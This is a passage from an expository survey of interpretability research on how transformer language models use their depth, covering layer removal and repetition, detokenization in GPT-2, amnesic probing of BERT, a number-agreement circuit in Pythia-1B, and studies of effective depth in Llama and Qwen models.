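In the final layers, the MLPs add larger vectors to the residual stream, and the entropy of the prediction keeps falling. To test whether late layers sharpen the prediction, Lad and colleagues took blocks of five layers and ran each layer twice before moving to the next. Repeating layers in the later half of the model lowered the entropy of the output, and repeating those at 80% to 90% of its depth also improved some benchmark scores. Every original layer still ran in this experiment, unlike in the Painters study, where copies of one layer replaced the others.

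Lad and colleagues caution that the boundaries between stages are approximate and that a single layer may take part in several stages. Their measurements are also averages, so individual tokens may follow different paths. They still describe the result in their closing discussion as "an ordered composition of specialized computational regimes", which is closer to the pipeline account than these caveats suggest. The preprint called the scheme a framework, but the abstract that NeurIPS published in 2025 for *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* calls it a hypothesis and renames the last stage "residual calibration".

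The four stages may not be specific to language. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) draws an analogy between them and how tabular foundation models, which predict missing labels in tables of data, work internally. These models also seem to build features, combine them into predictions and then calibrate the result. If the analogy holds, part of the progression may come from making predictions with a deep residual network on any kind of data, rather than from grammar or meaning.

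### How GPT-2's first layer finds related tokens

Most of the evidence for detokenization depends on which sentences researchers feed to the model. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) avoided this dependence by analyzing only the weights of the smallest GPT-2 model. They asked what its first attention layer would do with any pair of tokens.

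The input to that layer is simple enough to take apart. For token $i$ it is a word vector $e_i$ plus a position vector $p_i$, divided by a number $\sigma_i$ that standardizes its scale. An attention head scores an earlier token $j$ with a matrix $W$ and a vector $b$, both of which follow from its weights. Multiplying everything out gives six terms:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{e_i W e_j^\top + p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W e_j^\top + e_i W p_j^\top}{\sigma_i \sigma_j} + \frac{b\, e_j^\top + b\, p_j^\top}{\sigma_j}$$

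The term $e_i W e_j^\top$ depends on the two words but, apart from the scaling, not on their positions. It measures how strongly one word draws attention to another. For the token "iens", two of the twelve heads rank "sap", which would complete "sapiens", first in the whole vocabulary. For "tarian", one head ranks "Liber" first. For "Jackson", another head ranks "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" highest.

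Kamoda and colleagues scored each head by AUROC, which here is the probability that a pair of tokens that belong together gets a higher value than a pair that doesn't. Chance is 0.5. The best head reached 0.88, two others were at about 0.8, and the worst was at 0.29. Only some heads appear to specialize in finding the parts of a word or name.

The two position-only terms, $p_i W p_j^\top$ and $b\,p_j^\top$, favor nearby tokens. Kamoda and colleagues trace this to two patterns in the position vectors, one that changes steadily along the text and one shaped like a wave. Together with the word term, the position terms direct attention to tokens that are both related and close, as detokenization requires.

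This is good evidence for the first part of the proposed mechanism, at least in GPT-2. It shows which tokens attract attention, but not that the model then merges them into a single meaning. For the merging step, Kamoda and colleagues rely on earlier work, including a study by Geva and colleagues that found that early layers build up representations of multi-token names such as "Beats Music". The analysis by Kamoda and colleagues also covers only GPT-2, a small model with an older type of position vector.

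Detokenization fits both accounts' claim that early layers mostly reflect surface cues. A head can learn that "sap" often comes before "iens" without using any grammar. Since the same layer favors both related and nearby tokens, it may also begin to link words within short phrases, so joining tokens and analyzing phrases needn't be separate steps.

### Coarse order and hidden damage to syntax

The finding that models tolerate most swaps of neighboring layers counts against a pipeline with a different step in every layer, but not against a coarse order in which each step spans several layers. Suppose a 24-layer model ran a pipeline with four steps of six layers each. Only three of its 23 pairs of neighboring layers would lie on a boundary between steps. The other 20 swaps would stay within one step and might do little harm.

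The larger rearrangements are a stronger test, because reversing a wide block also reverses any steps inside it. But Sun and colleagues kept the outer layers in place, so the general progression from input to output remained. The comparison of vectors in Llama 2 suggests that the beginning, middle and end of the model use separate formats. Their results and the four stages are both compatible with a coarse order between these regions.

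A more serious problem for questions about language structure is that the measurements average over all kinds of words. Suppose one token in 200 is a verb whose number depends on a distant subject. Removing a layer could make the model choose the wrong form of every such verb and still leave more than 99% of its predictions unchanged. High average accuracy can hide such errors even when only verbs are counted, since Linzen and colleagues found that a network that received only the common nouns still got most verb forms right. None of the three benchmarks that Lad and colleagues used tests grammar directly.

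Removing a small part of a model can have a large effect on grammar. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* used sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail to select the 1% of units that responded most to each phenomenon. Switching these units off reduced average accuracy by 20.9% in Gemma and 12.7% in Mistral. The researchers chose the units for their response to syntax, so the damage from removing a whole layer may depend on how many of them it contains.

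*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) shows that the location of the damage matters too. The researchers divided the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B into eight groups of four and disrupted selected neurons in one group at a time. Disrupting the early groups caused the most grammatical errors, especially in subject-verb agreement and ellipsis (leaving out words that the reader has to supply), while disrupting the later groups had much weaker effects. Errors rose steadily as the researchers disrupted more groups together.

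They suggest that these early neurons build a syntactic framework that later layers depend on. The early location matches the order that probes find, but a disturbance in an early layer also has more layers to grow through, so it could cause more output errors even if the early neurons had no special role in syntax. Comparing the rise in grammatical errors with the rise in other errors would help distinguish these explanations.

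Among encoders, the effect of removing layers depends on the model. *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?* (2021) removed either the bottom six or the top six layers from BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. Losing the bottom layers hurt XLNet and RoBERTa more than BERT. According to the paper, training on a practical task pushes linguistic knowledge into RoBERTa's lower layers, while some of BERT's stays higher up. If so, BERT tolerates the loss better because its linguistic information is spread more widely, and even models with designs as similar as BERT's and RoBERTa's can differ greatly in how evenly they spread it.

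## Do later layers use what earlier layers computed?

Removing or swapping a whole layer disturbs everything that layer adds, so it can't show whether later layers depend on its grammatical information in particular. Probes can single out one kind of information, but a probe's success doesn't mean the model uses that information. Some researchers have tested for dependence by altering a single linguistic property inside a model and checking the model's output. Others have measured how much each layer's contribution changes when an earlier layer is missing.

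### Probe scores and grammatical choices

If models rely on the parse trees that probes recover, models with more accurate trees should make better grammatical choices. Agarwal and colleagues (EMNLP 2025) tested this prediction in the 32 models they had probed. They measured grammatical accuracy with BLiMP, a benchmark of 67 test sets with 1,000 pairs of English sentences each. The sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical detail, and a model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability.

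They used Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, a variant that rotates the vectors and then rescales each dimension, and a probe that predicts each word's parent in the tree. For each model, they chose a layer with good trees on newspaper text, ran the probe on BLiMP's acceptable sentences, and fitted a straight line through the 32 results:

$$\text{BLiMP accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{probe score}$$

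| Probe | Slope $\beta_1$ | p-value | Adjusted $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotated and rescaled | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Parent word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

A slope of 0.133 means a model with 10 points more correct links scores about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. Adjusted $R^2$ estimates the share of the differences between models that the probe score explains. With 32 models, these values correspond to correlations of about 0.28, 0.26 and 0, none of which is statistically significant.

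The structural probe's slope was slightly negative for subject-verb agreement, where one would most expect a parse to help. The only significant link was with anaphor agreement (matching "herself" to a female noun, for example), and Agarwal and colleagues distrust it. Their control probe, which captures similarity of word meaning rather than sentence structure, predicted the models' scores on irregular word forms, so an isolated correlation is weak evidence that syntax is responsible.

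They also checked, for individual sentences from four difficult test sets, whether the structural probe had found the link that seems to decide the answer, such as the one from subject to verb. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40% to 60% of cases. If the model were right half the time and the probe's errors were unrelated to the model's, this figure would be 50%.

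This is good evidence against using tree recovery to judge a model's grammatical knowledge, but weaker evidence that models don't use syntactic structure. A model needs only one or two syntactic links to choose a verb, and it may use them at a different layer from the one where trees are recovered best. BLiMP scores were also high for most models, which leaves little variation to explain. The study didn't alter any vectors, so it can't show how removing the trees would affect a model's choices.

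### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did alter the vectors. Their method removes one property from a layer and measures how well BERT-base predicts words without it. For word class, it works as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict word class from the vectors at the chosen layer.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the classifier relies on.
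3. Train a new classifier on the altered vectors and remove its directions too. Repeat until a classifier does at most one point better than always guessing the most common class.
4. Pass the altered vectors through the rest of BERT and compare its word predictions with the original ones.

If the rows of $W_i$ are the directions that the $i$th classifier uses, a projection matrix $P_i$ removes them:

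$$W_i P_i = 0 \qquad\qquad h' = P_k \cdots P_2 P_1 h$$

Here $h$ is the original vector and $h'$ is what remains after $k$ rounds. With 12 word classes, each round removes 12 directions. At BERT's top layer it took 22 rounds, which removed 264 of the vector's 768 dimensions.

Removing a third of a model's dimensions might harm it regardless of what information they contained, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows results for the top layer when BERT could see the word it had to predict. Before any removal, BERT got about 94% of these words right.

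| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right without the property | Words right without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Word class | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is readable but not used. Probes find them with over 80% accuracy, but BERT predicts words slightly better when they are removed. They may have been useful in lower layers and no longer matter at the top. Word class and entities do matter, since removing them hurt prediction far more than removing random directions. The result for dependency labels is hard to interpret, because both kinds of removal left hardly anything of the vectors. Across six properties, including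 a finer set of word classes, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much removing the property hurt prediction.

Losing word class also hurt BERT's predictions of some words more than others. Its accuracy at predicting hidden determiners fell from 82% to 17%, while its accuracy on hidden nouns fell from 43% to 34%. For example, it now predicted "rotate" instead of "and", "say" instead of "of", and "final" instead of "a". One likely reason is that word class narrows down the candidates far more for determiners than for nouns.

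### Removal at different layers

Elazar and colleagues then repeated the removal at every layer and trained new probes on the layers above to see whether the property came back. They also compared the drop in word-prediction performance with the drop from removing random directions.

When BERT's input included the word, later layers could largely restore its class after it was removed. Removing word class in one of the first seven layers lowered later probes' scores by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for removal in the upper layers. One plausible reason is that the method leaves much of the word's identity, from which later layers can recompute the class.

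With the word hidden, the later layers recovered much less after early removals. When the researchers removed word class at layer 2, probes on the later layers scored 33% to 42%, compared with 84% at the top of the unaltered model. Always guessing the most common class would score 32%. This is some of the best evidence in BERT for the dependence claim. The later layers evidently needed what the first two layers had computed about the hidden word and couldn't rebuild it from the rest of the network. However, the removal may also have erased related information that the later layers needed, and the recovery test had no comparison with random directions.

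The layers where removal hurt word prediction most also differed between the two conditions:

| Property | Word hidden | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| Word class | around layer 3, and layer 12 | layer 11 |
| Entities | layer 4 | layer 11 |
| Start of a phrase | layers 5 and 7 | |
| End of a phrase | layer 6 | |

When the word is hidden, word class matters in earlier layers than phrase boundaries do, as the pipeline account predicts. But when the word is visible, word class matters most at layer 11, although probes can read it at every layer. Elazar and colleagues contrast this with Tenney and colleagues' finding that word class comes early, and argue that removing a property shows which layers "are actually responsible for processing properties".

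That conclusion is too strong for visible words. If later layers can restore word class, removing it early will do little damage, even if an early layer normally computes it. Removing it at layer 11 leaves only one layer to repair the loss. The peak at layer 11 is therefore better evidence of where BERT can no longer make up for losing word class than of where BERT computes it.

If parsing depends on word class, as the strict pipeline account holds, then removing word class at layer 3 should make the parse harder to recover at layer 7. Elazar and colleagues tested whether word class itself returned in later layers and whether BERT could still predict words, but not whether the parse became harder to recover.

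### From the subject to the verb

Work on next-word predictors has traced grammatical information from one token to another. A common method is activation patching, in which the researcher runs the model on two sentences that differ in one respect, saves one token's vector at one layer in the first run, and uses it to replace the vector at the same position and layer in the second. If the output changes to match the first sentence, later layers must use something in that vector.

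*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model reads an active sentence and completes its passive version by naming the subject of the active one. Replacing the subject's vector changed the answer in early layers, but in late layers only replacing the final token's vector did. In the layers between, attention had moved the information about the subject to the final token, where the model produces its answer.

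Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, followed number agreement through Pythia-1B, a decoder with 16 layers numbered from 0 to 15. Their test sentences begin with phrases such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". They found a small set of components that controls most of the choice between "is" and "are":

| Token | Layers | Components | Apparent function |
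|---|---|---|---|
| Subject ("keys") | 1–12 | 10 MLP neurons | Strengthening the information that the noun is plural |
| Last word before the verb ("cabinet") | 13 | 1 attention head | Copying the subject's number |
| Last word before the verb | 14–15 | 8 MLP neurons | Raising or lowering the scores of the verb forms |

The team measured the model's preference as the logarithm of the correct verb's probability divided by the wrong verb's. On average, this gap was 3.48. When they replaced the activity of all these components with its average over many sentences, the gap fell to 0.76. When they replaced it with the activity from the sentence with the other number, the gap became −2.29, so the model now preferred the wrong verb. A complete switch would have given −3.48. These changes give two scores:

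$$\text{necessity} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} \approx 78\% \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} \approx 83\%$$

The same components had similar effects when a relative clause separated subject and verb, and in sentences from Wikipedia. They failed on sentences with an added adverb.

This is direct evidence of dependence in a grammatical task. The neurons in layers 14 and 15 depend on the grammatical number that the head in layer 13 copies, and the head depends on what lower layers have marked on the subject. This order fits a pipeline, but the neurons that mark number are scattered over layers 1 to 12, which fits the staged account better than a separate step for inflection. The circuit doesn't explain how the head finds "keys" instead of "cabinet", the part of the task that requires hierarchical structure.

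The layers Pythia-1B used for this changed during training. After about 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, it already chose the right verb in 99% of the pairs, but two heads in layer 15 carried the grammatical number. By step 18,000, the head in layer 13 had become the most important, and many of the same neurons now fed into it. Ten training runs of a smaller Pythia model showed similar shifts between heads. The layer at which a model uses number is therefore partly an accident of training, even when the behavior hardly changes.

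The neurons on the subject respond strongly to plural nouns, but to singular nouns about as weakly as to words that aren't nouns. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found the same asymmetry using sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a vector as a short list of features from a much larger set. Removing the features for "plural" from a subject such as "men" made Pythia-70M produce singular verbs, while removing those for "singular" had less effect. Tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. These models seem to treat the singular as the default and pass on a signal only for the plural.

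### Alternative routes

A component can track a grammatical relation without being essential to how the model handles it. Earlier work had found four attention heads, in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 of the smallest GPT-2 model, that consistently link verbs to their subjects. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) forced all four to attend to the wrong noun.

Their sentences include "The flower by the bed is", which should continue with "blooming" if the subject is the flower and "made" if it is the bed. They placed the model's preference on a scale where 1 matches its behavior when the flower is the only noun and 0 matches its behavior when the bed is. The average was 0.94 for the unaltered model and 0.72 with the four heads redirected. If these heads alone determined which noun was the subject, redirecting them should have brought the average below 0.5.

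Redirecting four random heads had a larger effect on this measure than redirecting the subject-verb heads in 12% of simulated samples, so it isn't certain that the subject-verb heads have a special role. On a second measure that covered the whole vocabulary, the random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5% of samples. Timkey and Linzen suggest that information about the subject also reaches the prediction through other parts of the network, or that the subject-verb heads mattered earlier in training. Pythia-1B's change of heads makes the second explanation plausible, but GPT-2 has no public checkpoints from the middle of its training to test it on.

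*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) tests a much smaller transformer, with two layers and one attention head per layer, trained only on subject-verb agreement. The model was over 99% accurate, even with three misleading nouns. In three of four training runs, blocking attention from the verb to its subject in one layer reduced accuracy to about 50%. In the fourth, some of the information went through the other layer. Redundancy in a larger model can therefore hide a dependence that is obvious in a small one, so an intervention that changes little doesn't prove that the information was unimportant.

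Information can also become readable well before it affects the answer. Lu and colleagues patched vectors between sentences like "John promised Mary to leave", where the model has to work out who is leaving. In two instruction-tuned models, the patch had its largest effect ten layers above the layer where a probe worked best (layer 26 versus layer 16 in one of them). They didn't find this delay in two models without instruction tuning. With only four models, it is unclear how general this difference is, but the results show that the layer where a probe works best needn't be the layer where changing the information has the largest effect.

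### How skipping a layer affects later layers

The interventions above each test one property. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured dependence between layers directly, whatever the layers compute. They skipped layer $s$ and recorded how much the contribution of each later layer $l$ to the residual stream changed:

$$r_{s \to l} = \frac{\lVert c_l - \bar{c}_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}$$

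Here $c_l$ is what layer $l$ normally adds and $\bar{c}_l$ is what it adds when layer $s$ is missing. If layer 2 adds 3 whether or not layer 1 has run, the change is 0. If it adds 3 after layer 1 has run and nothing otherwise, the change is 1. If each layer doubles its input and the starting value is 10, layer 2 normally adds 20 but adds only 10 without layer 1, so the change is 0.5. Swapping the two doubling layers would leave the output the same, so this measure can detect a dependence that a swap would miss.

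Skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B strongly changed what later layers did. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on the layers above it, although these layers were about equally important for the final prediction. Csordás and colleagues reported the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so a low value means even the most affected token changed little. They conclude that layers in the second half mostly make independent adjustments to the prediction.

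In a second version, they skipped the layer only for tokens up to a certain point and measured the effect on the tokens that followed. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. So the model hardly uses what most layers in its second half compute about one token when it processes the next ones.

The main results come from ten grade-school math problems, so they concern computation in general, and a grammatical link that is rare in such text could have gone unnoticed. In Pythia-1B, for example, the neurons that pass on a subject's grammatical number are found as high as layer 12 of 16. But the division between the halves agrees with two findings on language. The best parse trees were in the first half for most of the models that Agarwal and colleagues probed, and Lad and colleagues saw next-word predictions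 start to form around the midpoint. If a pipeline of dependent linguistic steps exists, most of it probably has to fit into the lower half of the network.

Csordás and colleagues also compared the direction of each layer's contribution with that of the residual stream. After the first few layers, contributions in the first half of the model tended to point against the stream, which suggests that these layers remove information. From around the middle, contributions tended to strengthen what the stream already contained. If layers remove earlier results, that would contradict the pipeline account's claim that later layers leave those results unchanged, but this measure can't show whether the removed information was linguistic.

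### Problems with several steps

A problem that takes several steps offers another test of dependence. If each step needs the result of the one before, a later step has to happen in a higher layer, and longer problems should use more of the model's depth. Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score, which averages the layer numbers weighted by each layer's importance $e_l$:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l \cdot e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

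Importance here means the layer's effect on later tokens. This importance score didn't rise with the difficulty of math problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question.

Csordás and colleagues also replaced one token's vector at one layer with an uninformative average, to see up to which layer the model's output depended on it. In an arithmetic problem, all the numbers and operators mattered until about the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, and those for later steps didn't matter for longer than the others. They infer that the model doesn't solve subproblems in successive layers and then combine the results.

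Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this work to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used three definitions of the depth at which a model changes from computing new features to refining its prediction. The table gives this depth as a share of all layers for the instruction-tuned models on grade-school math.

| Model | Layers | Contributions start to strengthen the stream | Prediction halfway to its final form | Top five words start to match the final ones |
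|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

By the first definition, the share stays at around 70% to 75% as the models grow. It also changes little across commonsense questions, grade-school math and competition math, or when models are trained to write out long chains of reasoning. Hu and colleagues conclude that models don't use more layers for harder problems, and that reasoning models improve by writing more steps. But the three definitions place the change at quite different depths, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. For one small model, the second definition puts the change at 7% of the depth on one dataset and at 75% on another.

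Newer results partly conflict with this. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested models on short stories about families. A two-step story says that John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister, and the model has to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with "daughter". The main analyses used stories with two to ten steps. In some of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens began to show correct answers several layers earlier for the easier stories than for the harder ones.

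The patching experiments also showed that models generally used more layers to combine information from different tokens as the chain grew, mainly by starting in earlier layers. This isn't what we'd expect if each additional step happened in a later layer than the previous ones. Further training on the task made the models' use of depth more adaptive.

The choice of tokens may explain part of the disagreement. Csordás and colleagues and Hu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of an answer, while Curth and colleagues examined a single token. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that when a fact takes several tokens to state, the first token needs more layers than the rest. An average over the whole answer could therefore hide the extra layers used at the one token where the model has to work something out.

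None of these tasks isolates grammar. Working out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter requires combining relations across sentences, whereas parsing "The keys to the cabinet" requires combining words into phrases. A model could build phrases in successive layers without using more depth for harder math. These studies are evidence against the idea that models generally solve problems in dependent steps, with one group of layers per step, but they don't establish whether models process sentence structure that way.

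### Mapping a shallow model onto a deeper one

Extra layers could allow a deeper model to take steps for which a shallow one has no room. Csordás and colleagues looked for such steps by comparing Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, with the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map $f$ to predict the larger model's vector from the smaller one's, and measured the relative error:

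$$\text{error}_{m,l} = \frac{\lVert h_l^{\text{14B}} - f(h_m^{\text{1.5B}}) \rVert}{\lVert h_l^{\text{14B}} \rVert}$$

Layers of the smaller and larger models matched best at the same relative depth. For example, layer 14 of the smaller model corresponds roughly to layer 24 of the larger one. If the larger model added new steps at the end, its upper layers should be hard to predict from any layer of the smaller one. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

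This favors the staged account, as does the stretching of BERT's linguistic tasks. But the maps cover everything in the vectors, so they don't show that grammar in particular stretches. A best match can also be far from perfect, and the deeper model may do something new in the part the map fails to predict.

*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reaches a related conclusion from how vectors change between layers. It finds that most layers in large language models don't work by "compositional assembly", in which layers build increasingly abstract representations, with syntax early, meaning in the middle and complex reasoning later. It also estimates that the part of the prediction error that depends on depth is roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so doubling the layers would halve that part. This again concerns prediction in general. Even if most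 layers make small, similar adjustments, a few could still form a chain of dependent steps, like the one that passes a subject's number to the verb in Pythia-1B.
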